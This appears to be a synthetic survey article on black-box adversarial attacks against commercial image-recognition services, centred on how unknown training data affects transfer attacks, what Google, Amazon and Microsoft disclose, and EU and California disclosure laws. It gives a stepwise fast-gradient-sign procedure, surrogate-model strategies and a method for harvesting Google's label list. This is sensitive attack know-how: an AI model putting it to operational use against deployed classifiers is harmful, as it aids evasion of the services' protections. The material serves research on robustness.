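# Unknown training data in commercial image-recognition services and its effect on black-box attacks

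## Black-box attacks and what an attacker may not know

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "tiger cat" or "police van". Current classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer first chooses how the operations are arranged, which is called the architecture. The developer then runs the network on a large set of labelled images, called the training data, and adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels. Academic work on classifiers relies heavily on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 categories.

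Companies also sell classification as a service. A customer sends a picture to a programming interface (API) and gets back a few labels, often with scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of Google Cloud Vision that sorted pictures into several thousand categories and returned at most ten per picture, with confidence scores that did not add up to one. Google published no list of the labels. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that customers of such services get predictions without information about how the provider trained the model.

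### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too faint to see could alter a network's answer to a picture, and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. The researchers took a series of photographs that AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, recognised correctly and altered each one until the network labelled it "ostrich". On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers correct, while far smaller adversarial changes left none correct on the network for which the researchers had computed them.

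Some notation makes the attacker's aim precise. Let $x$ be a picture, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and $y$ its correct category. Let $V$ be the target model (the letter stands for "victim") and $\delta$ the change that the attacker adds, the perturbation. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer:

$$V(x+\delta) \neq y$$

A targeted attack seeks one wrong answer $t$, which the attacker has chosen in advance:

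$$V(x+\delta) = t, \quad t \neq y$$

Both attacks have to stay within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, most often a limit on the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

Ordinary image files store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses that budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, gives 16/255 as common practice. A larger budget makes the attack easier and the alteration more visible, so success rates at different budgets are not directly comparable.

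### From a surrogate's gradient to an altered image

An attacker who has a model can calculate a good $\delta$ instead of searching for it. The attacker usually does this with the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. During training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient, which lists how the loss depends on each pixel value, then uses it to change the pixels so that the loss rises.

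Computing a gradient this way requires the model's parameters, which an API customer does not have. The attacker therefore computes it on a surrogate model $S$, trained privately or downloaded, and hopes that the resulting attack also works on the API's model. With the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the procedure has four steps.

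1. Feed $x$ into the surrogate and compute the loss $\ell(S(x), y)$.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x \ell(S(x), y)$, whose sign gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in that direction: $\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(S(x), y))$, cutting off anything that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Send $\tilde{x}$ to the target $V$.

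For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for the wrong answer.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough with a purely linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size $m$ and every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. Suppose each pixel value changes by 0.01, the average weight size is 0.01, and the input has about 150,000 pixel values, which is typical for a classifier. The sum shifts by 15, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because about as many pixels push the sum up as push it down. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough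 for small changes to add up in the same way.

Later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, which helps on the surrogate but can make the attack less effective on other networks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with a network called ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the one-step method misled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and the ten-step version on 99.6%. On VGG-16, a different network, the success rate fell from 54.6% to 36.5% because the extra steps had fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50. Adding momentum, so that each step also follows the earlier gradients, raised the success rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%.

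In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial picture on a surrogate model and then sends it to the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different pictures and uses the answers to improve the next one. These queries cost money and may attract notice. Both are black-box attacks because neither needs the target's parameters.

It is less obvious why a transfer attack works, since the first three steps make no use of the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared several large ImageNet models and found that their gradients were almost at right angles but their decision boundaries lined up well. They also found that untargeted examples transferred easily between models, while targeted ones computed with existing methods almost never kept their chosen label. Jalwana,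 Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, offer the explanation that two networks that have learned the same data well end up with similar internal representations of it, even if their parameters differ. If they are right, transfer attacks succeed partly because the models share training data, and an experiment that uses the same data for both models assumes something an attacker would have to supply.

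### What the attacker may lack

"Black box" can mean that an attacker lacks any of several kinds of knowledge about a model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) divides an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the parameters. For images, the features are the pixels, which the attacker knows. An attacker targeting an image service may not know the parameters, the architecture, the individual training images, the distribution those images came from, or the list of categories.

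A black-box attacker, by definition, does not know the target model's parameters. The attacker can often guess the architecture, because developers reuse a small number of well-known designs. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives its simulated attacker the target's exact architecture and defends this as realistic for the same reason.

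Two early black-box experiments differed in what the attackers knew about the training data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) uploaded MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits, to machine-learning services at Amazon and Google, then attacked the models the services trained on it. Using a surrogate built with 800 queries and a large perturbation budget of 0.3, they made the Amazon model misread 96% of the altered digits. They had no access to the models' parameters, but they had chosen the training data themselves. Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai, a commercial image service, without knowing its model, training data or full set of labels, which is much closer to the position of an outsider attacking a finished product.

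The distribution is the pool of pictures from which a training set comes, defined by what kinds of pictures it holds and how common each kind is. An attacker usually knows something about it. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone who knows a classifier's task also knows roughly what it learned from, so a model for telling animals apart must have seen pictures of animals. But this knowledge is limited. Those pictures could be studio portraits of dogs or blurred phone snapshots of them, and a general service with thousands of labels reveals less about its training data than a specialised one.

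Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) set out to test the APIs of large technology companies but did not know what data to train a surrogate on, so they designed the experiment in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* to study that problem. For each of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing, and kept 10,000 from each. The two sets had the same categories but different sources, roughly as they would if an attacker and a company each gathered pictures for the same job. The researchers also varied the balance between categories, since a company may have nine pictures of cats for every picture of a dog while the attacker has equal numbers.

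Developers often pretrain a network on one collection of images and then train it further on another, so "the training data" may mean two collections, and the attacker might have only the first. Mamede and colleagues distinguished between the two in their set of 60 detectors for faked faces, half pretrained on ImageNet and half on face-recognition data.

### Complete, partial and no overlap

Richards and colleagues supply a convenient notation. $D_S$ is the surrogate's training set and $D_V$ the target's; $Y_S$ and $Y_V$ are the two sets of labels. Image overlap is the share of individual pictures that the training sets have in common:

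$$\frac{|D_S \cap D_V|}{\max(|D_S|, |D_V|)}$$

Overlap between the training sets $D_S$ and $D_V$ is complete when $D_S = D_V$, absent when $D_S \cap D_V = \varnothing$, and partial otherwise. Label overlap is defined the same way for $Y_S$ and $Y_V$. Distribution overlap depends on the pools the images are drawn from, not on the number of files the sets share. It is complete when both sets are samples from the same pool, partial when the pools agree only for some kinds of picture, and absent when the pools have nothing in common.

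"No overlap" between an attacker's training data and a company's can describe two different situations. In the first, the datasets share no images but have the same distribution, as when 60,000 animal photographs are shuffled and split in half, with the attacker training on one half and the company on the other. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST this way, and a fairly large share of the adversarial examples from one half also misled networks trained on the other. If the company instead trained on 30,000 chest X-rays, the datasets would still share no images, but their distributions and labels would also differ, which would leave the attacker much worse off.

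| Surrogate's data and target's data | Image overlap | Distribution overlap | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same collection, used twice | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Two random halves of one photo collection | None | Complete | Complete |
| Half of the target's photos are public, half private and of another kind; the attacker has the public half | Partial | Partial | Complete |
| The same dog photos, labelled by breed for one model and by coat colour for the other | Complete | Complete | None |
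| Animal photographs and chest X-rays | None | None | None |

The literature uses the three grades of overlap in both senses. Richards and colleagues count shared images, so by their definition the two halves have no overlap. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), which uses the grades to classify published attacks, defines them by distributions and labels, so the same two halves overlap completely. A success rate reported under "no overlap" or "complete overlap" means little unless the reader knows which definition the experimenters used.

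### Unknown data and data without overlap

"Unknown" describes what the attacker knows. "No overlap" describes the two training sets, whatever anybody knows about them. Neither implies the other.

A company might train its classifier on ImageNet without disclosing it. If an attacker downloads a public ImageNet model as a surrogate, the two models' training data then overlap completely, or almost completely, but the attacker can't be sure of this. An attacker may also know a fair amount about the training data without having any of it. For example, they may have good reason to believe that a hospital trained its model only on its own patients' scans, none of which ever left the building.

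A provider's hidden training data can still include public images. Mamede and colleagues therefore treat partial overlap between the target's and the attacker's training data as realistic, since a target may have learned from a mixture of public and private images and the attacker can obtain the public ones. Suya and colleagues instead call the no-overlap setting the closest to real APIs, because providers hide their training data. In the scenario that Richards and colleagues studied, the attacker can only guess at the overlap and has one attempt. An experiment with no overlap therefore tests one situation such an attacker might be in, but gives little evidence of how likely that situation is.

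Most published attacks are tested with a surrogate model that shares training data with the target. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...*, a study of attacks between models with different categories, called the unstated assumption that the surrogate was trained on the target's dataset a glaring weakness of transfer research. Jalwana and colleagues reviewed 18 published techniques and found that nearly all had been tested with overlapping training data; the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues is among the few exceptions. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) starts from the premise that real attackers rarely have the defender's data distribution. Richards and colleagues add that companies talk fairly freely about the kinds of model they use but seldom release their labelled data, so an outsider will probably know less about the images than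 about the network. The published success rates therefore depend largely on knowledge of the training data, which is what an attacker on a commercial service is least likely to have, and it is unclear how well the attacks would work without it.

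## What image services disclose about their training data

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell general image recognition and document it at length, including the lighting and image sizes that suit it best, but they describe the training images in a phrase or not at all. The table also covers three other facts that would help an attacker build a surrogate model: the list of labels, the architecture, and whether customers' own pictures are used for training.

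| Service | Training images | Label list | Architecture | Customers' pictures used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision, label detection | Not described | Unpublished; over 10,000 labels in 2017 | Not given | No |
| Google Cloud Vision, object detection | Not named | More than 550 classes | ResNet-101 backbone, as of 2019 | No |
| Amazon Rekognition, label detection | Not described | Published since 2021; thousands of labels | Not given | Yes, unless the customer opts out |
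| Amazon Rekognition, face matching | "Large training datasets" | None; the service returns a similarity score | Processing steps only | Yes, unless the customer opts out |
| Microsoft Azure Image Analysis | "Billions of text-image pairs" | Thousands of tags | Model named (Florence), design not given | No |

### Google

Google has given the most detail about architecture, in a model card, a short public document about a model's performance and limits. *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019) introduced model cards for Cloud Vision's face detection and object detection features. Label detection, which tags a picture as a whole, had none.

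Google's *Object Detection* model card covers the feature that draws a box around each object and names it. Google describes the model as a single-shot detector, which does this for all the objects in one pass. Its backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into visual features, is ResNet-101. An attacker could use that information directly, because ResNet-101 is a standard design and trained copies are free to download.

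The card gives neither the name nor the size of the training set. Google tested the model on about 40,000 images from the validation part of Open Images, a public collection with 600 classes of object, and on an unnamed internal set of about 5,000 photographs of consumer products. It says both test sets come from different sources than the training data. Taken literally, this means the model did not learn from the pool of photographs from which Open Images was drawn, so a surrogate trained on Open Images would share many labels with the target but few training pictures. Google may only have meant that it kept the test pictures out of training, since elsewhere in the card it simply calls the two sets distinct from the training set.

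Google states in the model card's overview that the model can recognise 518 of the 600 Open Images classes, but further down it gives the figure as 547. For a surrogate trained on all 600 classes, the label overlap would be 86% or 91% respectively, assuming the target has no more than 600 classes. Google does not explain the discrepancy, but the figures may come from different versions of the model.

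The accuracy results are weaker evidence about the training data. On Open Images the model did well on cars and animals and badly on toys and food. This might be because its training data included few pictures of toys and food, or because those objects are harder to name. Google notes that a model that distinguishes between several foods tends to score worse than one that only recognises food.

Google's object-detection model card probably no longer describes the model that customers use. Google Cloud announced an improved model in its *Vision release notes* in December 2023. It planned to make that model the default after 90 days and to withdraw the old one 90 days later, around June 2024. Google did not publish the new model's architecture in the notes, so it may be a retrained ResNet-101 or a different design. Google's *Model Cards* page now groups the object-detection card with "previous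 iterations" of its documentation.

Label detection has changed several times as well. In June 2017 Google announced a better model, which it said recognised more than 10,000 entities. In February 2020 it replaced labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person", and it introduced further models in late 2020 and August 2024. Google may also have made changes it did not announce. In *Model changes*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer complained that the service no longer returned objects it had found around June 2021, and asked how Google announces what it supports. The reply pointed to the release notes, which listed no change to the default model. An attacker who spends weeks studying the service may therefore attack a different model from the one studied.

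Google says in its Google Cloud *Data Usage FAQ*, last updated in August 2026, that it does not train or improve Cloud Vision with the images customers send, so the training data must come from other sources.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon is far more open than Google about labels. In July 2021, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let customers download complete lists of the labels its Rekognition service supports and the objects it can draw a box around (AWS, 2021). Each label also comes with its place in a hierarchy. For example, "Car" belongs under "Vehicle", which belongs under "Transportation" (AWS, *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*). An attacker can compare the labels with a surrogate model's categories before sending Rekognition any images.

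The same FAQs contain almost nothing about the training images. AWS says it keeps improving its models by "sourcing new training data" but doesn't name a source. It updates the label models frequently in response to customer feedback and returns a version number with its results. An attacker can tell from a new version number that the model has changed, but not how.

AWS publishes a "service card" for face matching, which applies to the release current in October 2024. According to the card, the service finds the face in a picture, crops it and turns it upright, converts it into a list of numbers called a face vector, and compares that vector with the vector of another face. The card does not include the design of the network that produces the vectors. AWS describes the training data as "large training datasets" that capture many kinds of variation across many people. It reports the tests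 in much more detail. An outside laboratory checked the service on six groups of people, divided by skin tone and gender, and the lowest rate of correct matches in any group was 99.97185%.

Unlike Google, AWS may use customers' pictures to improve Rekognition and its other AI products unless the customer opts out. If it does, some of Rekognition's training images are private pictures that no attacker could collect, so complete image overlap with Rekognition would be impossible.

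In a transparency note, Microsoft credits many of the improvements in version 4.0 of its vision service to Florence, a model trained with billions of text-image pairs, such as pictures with captions. Florence therefore learned from descriptions, not only from a fixed list of categories. Microsoft says Florence can recognise millions of kinds of object, although the tagging feature uses only thousands. Microsoft does not say in the note where the pairs came from, so it is unclear how many also appear in public collections of web images.

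Microsoft is more specific about celebrity recognition, which only approved customers can use. The feature covers around a million faces, and Microsoft says its sources include IMDb, Wikipedia and prominent LinkedIn users. The company says it tests its models on public, internal and customer-donated datasets but doesn't name them. In its product information for Azure Vision, it also says that it deletes customers' images after processing and does not train on them.

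Microsoft will shut down the Image Analysis API on 25 September 2028 and suggests several replacements, depending on the customer's needs. One is SigLIP, a public model from Google that matches pictures with text. If a customer switched to an unmodified copy of SigLIP, an attacker could download the same model and would not need a surrogate. Another is OpenAI's GPT series, whose parameters are as inaccessible as the current service's.

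### An attempt to collect Google's labels

Amazon lets customers download its label list, but Google's customers have to piece the list together from individual answers. *Google Cloud Vision API Class List* (Mathew, 2023) describes an attempt to do this for Nyckel, a competitor that sells custom image classifiers. The article ends with an advertisement for Nyckel's product.

Mathew took pictures from LAION-400M, a public list of links to images across the web. The procedure was simple:

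1. Pick one file of the list at random, discard images less than 224 pixels wide or high, and choose 100,000 of the remaining links.
2. Check which links still work, which left about 75,000.
3. Send the pictures to Google's label detection, 15 at a time, and store every label that had not come up before.
4. Repeat with another file and plot the number of different labels against the number of pictures.

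Mathew hoped the curve would flatten, which would have meant that few labels remained to be found. New labels were still appearing when Mathew stopped, after more than 400,000 pictures and several hundred dollars in fees. Mathew nevertheless concluded from the shape of the curve that the list contained a large majority of Google's labels.

That conclusion is uncertain because a search of this kind finds common labels quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose Google returns a certain label for a share $p$ of the pictures on the web. After $n$ random pictures, the probability that the label has not yet appeared is

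$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A label that fits one picture in 100,000 has a 2% chance of never appearing among the results for 400,000 pictures, and a label that fits one in a million has a 67% chance. A 95% chance of finding the rarer label would take about three million pictures and cost several thousand dollars at the prices Mathew paid. The labels collected include names as obscure as "Carcharhiniformes", an order of sharks, so Google's list evidently has many rare entries, but nobody outside the company can say how many were still missing.

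There is also reason to doubt the harvested list. Mathew reports that it contained some car makes and models but no label for "car", "sedan" or "pickup". That would be strange for a general tagging service after 400,000 pictures from the web, and Google's card for its separate object-detection model lists cars among the objects that model recognises best. Mathew does not explain the gap, and the gap supports the article's argument that customers may need a product like Nyckel's. The list is also out of date, because Google replaced the label model in August 2024.

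An incomplete list of a service's labels can be enough for a targeted attack, since the attacker can choose the wrong answer they want the service to give from the labels already found. But the labels reveal very little about the training images. If Google's service can return "Carcharhiniformes", an attacker can infer that the company had pictures of such sharks, but not how many or what they looked like.

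### Why companies keep the data to themselves

None of the service documents gives a reason for leaving out the training images. Lawsuits, regulators and studies of AI companies suggest several reasons, but mostly for generative models, which produce text or pictures instead of choosing labels. Applying those reasons to image recognition is an inference, though the same companies often sell both.

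Competition is the reason developers give most openly for withholding training data. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued California over a law that requires information about training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI argued its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found xAI's trade-secret argument too abstract. The commercial motive is still easy to understand in image recognition. AWS tells customers to buy Rekognition instead of building a model because collecting, cleaning and labelling pictures is slow and expensive. A competitor who could copy the training set would avoid much of that work.

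Privacy gives Amazon a stronger reason to withhold its training data than it gives Google or Microsoft. AWS promises that only authorised employees can see customers' content and that it has controls to prevent disclosure. If Amazon has trained on customers' pictures, it could hardly publish the whole training set without breaking that promise, but it could still describe the rest of the data or give totals. Google and Microsoft say that their training sets contain no customers' pictures, so they can't appeal to the same promise. Photographs of people from other sources may still raise privacy problems for them.

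Copyright gives companies a reason to be vague even about publicly available data. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* argues that a vague disclosure is easier to defend in court than a specific one, but it offers little evidence of what companies intend. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) provides some indirect support. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin assessed the training-data summaries that EU law now requires and found that none mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Fear of being sued would explain these omissions, but companies could also be saying as little as possible about everything.

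Licences may limit what a company can disclose about its training data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that developers buy data from news publishers and online platforms, and that outsiders know little about the contracts, including their cost. Image services might have similar agreements with photo agencies, and these might forbid naming the seller. Both are guesses, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft do not describe any such contracts in their service documents.

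Frequent retraining makes disclosure harder. AWS keeps adding data and updating its models, so a detailed description of a training set could be out of date within months. But retraining doesn't explain why there is no description at all, because a company can date a description, as AWS does on its face-matching card, and publish a new one when the model changes. None of the companies cites protection against attacks as a reason for secrecy.

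### Disclosure rules and their reach

The European Union has gone furthest in making developers describe their training data. Its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

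Providers have to follow a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For images, it asks for the following:

- **Size:** one of three bands, namely under a million images, a million to a billion, or over a billion.
- **Public datasets:** the name of every "large" one, meaning a dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that kind in the training set.
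- **Pictures collected from the web:** the names of the crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content.
- **Licensed data:** only whether the provider has licensing agreements and whether they cover images.
- **Users' data:** whether the provider trained on it, and which products it came from.

Whether the duty covers an image-recognition service depends on the meaning of "general-purpose". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model meets the test if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the test is only an indication, and that a model with a narrow range of uses, such as one trained only to sharpen images, does not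 count. An ordinary image tagger picks labels from a fixed list and does not generate sentences or pictures, so it most likely falls outside the duty. This is an inference from the test, as neither source discusses taggers.

It is less clear whether Microsoft's Florence qualifies. The service that uses it also writes captions, which are a form of language, and Microsoft says Florence can recognise objects well beyond the service's own tags. Microsoft's transparency note does not state how much computation the training took. If Florence qualifies and was on the EU market before August 2025, its summary is due in August 2027, about a year before Microsoft shuts the service down.

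By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's public record of compliance, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries that the researchers had found and 46 models that they believed should have one but did not. Cloud Vision, Rekognition and Florence appear on neither list. Their absence fits the view that taggers are exempt, but it is weak evidence, because the researchers describe their list of missing summaries as preliminary and it may not yet include models with a 2027 deadline.

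California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes its requirement as a high-level summary of the datasets used in development. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists what developers have to cover:

- where the data came from, when they collected it and whether collection continues
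- whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information
- whether they bought or licensed it
- whether they used synthetic data

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries, according to Hattingh, a commentator on the case. xAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the Knight Institute argued in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief for upholding public access to such information.

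The Californian law is clearer about image taggers. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the duty as applying to developers of "a generative artificial intelligence system or service" that Californians can use. A tagger does not generate anything in the usual sense, so its developer would not have to publish anything. A company that sold tagging and image generation in one product would have to describe the generator's training data, but an outsider could not assume that the tagger was trained on the same images.

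A third source of information is what companies disclose voluntarily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, scores large AI developers on 100 questions about their disclosures. In 2025 it covered 13 companies, and the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. The researchers had rewritten many of the questions, so part of the drop may come from a harder test. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Google and Amazon were in a middle group that averaged 36, and Microsoft was not scored.

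The index measures each company's flagship model, not its image-recognition API, so Google's score is for its main general-purpose model and is only indirect evidence about Cloud Vision. The score does make an oversight a less likely explanation for the silence about Cloud Vision. One question in the index is whether the developer describes the data in enough detail for an outsider to replicate it, which is more than the EU requires and close to what an attacker would want to know.

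### How much a summary would help an attacker

If a provider published an EU summary for an image-recognition model, the names of public datasets would be the most useful part to an attacker, who could download those datasets and train a surrogate on some of the target's own training images. The attacker could also collect new pictures from the websites listed in the summary to obtain a similar distribution, without sharing many individual images with the target.

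But the Commission deliberately leaves out the proportions. A model might be trained on two billion images, 20 million of them from public datasets. A public dataset of one million images would then make up 5% of the public part, so the provider would have to name it, even though it was only 0.05% of the whole training set. An attacker reading the summary would learn the dataset's name and that the total exceeded one billion images, but could not tell whether the dataset supplied 0.05% of the images or half of them.

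Licensed pictures would be even harder to replace, because the provider has to reveal only that they exist. The summary also need not include each picture's labels or exactly how the provider selected the data. The Commission writes that it designed the form to keep such commercially sensitive details confidential. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, for example by finding out whether a company trained on their work, and that takes much less information than rebuilding the training set.

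Providers have disclosed less than the form requires. When the AI Accountability Lab reviewed the summaries available in August 2026, none identified the websites the company had crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its periodic versions the company had used. An attacker would therefore not know which of the archive's pages the model was trained on.

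The researchers grade each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The usefulness grade measures how well a summary serves people with legal rights in the data, though attackers would also benefit from knowing the sources. The differences among image generators show that vagueness is partly a choice. On the AI Accountability Lab tracker, Bria AI's model Bria 3.2 has a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Midjourney's family of image and video models has a D and a D+.

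The rules may matter more for image recognition as general-purpose models replace specialised services. A customer who follows Microsoft's advice to move from Image Analysis to a GPT model may get one with a public summary. OpenAI has published one for GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers gave that summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

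## How success changes when the attacker trains on different images

Attacks transfer partly because models trained on similar images learn similar features, so an attacker without a company's training images needs to know how similar their own must be. Keeping the training set secret protects a service well if two networks share weaknesses only because they learned from the same individual photographs. But if the weaknesses come from the kinds of photographs used, the attacker can collect similar ones.

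### The first experiment with split data

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST digits into two halves of 30,000 training images and trained three small networks. Networks A and B had different designs and were trained on the first half. The third had the same design as A but was trained on the second half. The researchers then altered separate test images just enough for one network to misclassify all of them, and tested the other two on the altered images. They repeated the test with larger changes, raising the average change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

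| Altered images computed on | Tested on | Same training images? | Errors, smallest change | Errors, enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first half | B, first half | Yes | 26.2% | 98% |
| B, first half | A, first half | Yes | 6.3% | 96% |
| A, first half | A, second half | No | 5.9% | 43% |
| B, first half | A, second half | No | 5.1% | 22% |
| A, second half | A, first half | No | 8.2% | 27% |
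| A, second half | B, first half | No | 8.2% | 50% |

With the smallest changes, few altered images fooled a second network, whether or not it had trained on the same images as the attacker's. With larger changes, networks trained on the same images misread almost all the altered images, while networks trained on different images misread between 22% and 50%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3%. An attacker without the exact training images therefore lost between half and three-quarters of the successes, but still did far better than random noise. These were very small networks reading digits, so the percentages are a poor guide to results on photographs.

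### Predictive but fragile features

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the near-linear behaviour of networks as the first explanation of why adversarial examples work across architectures and training sets. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the pictures instead. They call any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number a feature, for example a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two categories, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct category:

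$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is also robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs contain many features that pass the first test and fail the second. People don't notice these fragile features, but a network uses them because they help it to get the right answer. The researchers checked this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

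1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and pick another category, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures only.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

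When the researchers picked the wrong labels at random, the new network got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, the wrong label followed a fixed rule, so everything visible in a picture consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the category in real photographs.

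Fragile features may explain why attacks transfer without shared images. If these features belong to the distribution the images come from, two networks trained on separate samples from it will probably learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that changes those features will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this when they trained five architectures on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from the pictures were also the ones that attacks from ResNet-50 misled most often. But the researchers did not give the networks separate samples of photographs, so the experiment does not show how often attacks still transfer when the images differ.

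*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) argues that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran's attack alters images to push one network towards a chosen wrong answer and ten other networks towards the correct one. The altered images misled the first network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the chosen wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. For an ordinary attack, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, so sharing training data does not guarantee that an attack will transfer.

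Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from useful features, and that new networks could learn almost nothing about ordinary photographs from Nakkiran's altered pictures, which strengthens the link between useful features and transfer. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a different weakness in their evidence. Faint traces of robust features had got into their own altered pictures and could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment. The leak leaves most of the accuracy unexplained, and fragile features may account for that remainder.

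Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise an objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that matters more for attacks on commercial services. They made pictures that contained only the fragile features used by a network trained on labels, then trained other kinds of model on them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, a network trained on labels kept about 65% of the accuracy it reached with normal pictures. A diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures and needs no labels, kept about 14%. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between models that had learned in different ways.

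Which fragile features a model learns thus depends on the training method as well as the images. Microsoft's Florence learned from images paired with text, so a surrogate trained on fixed categories might be a poor substitute for it even if the attacker had all the same images. Li and colleagues did not test training on images and text, so this is only a possibility.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose that attacks exploit overlap between the features a network represents. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. Changing one feature then disturbs others, and an attacker can add up these disturbances. The researchers studied toy networks, such as one with seven features in two dimensions, and varied how the features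 occurred together in the training data.

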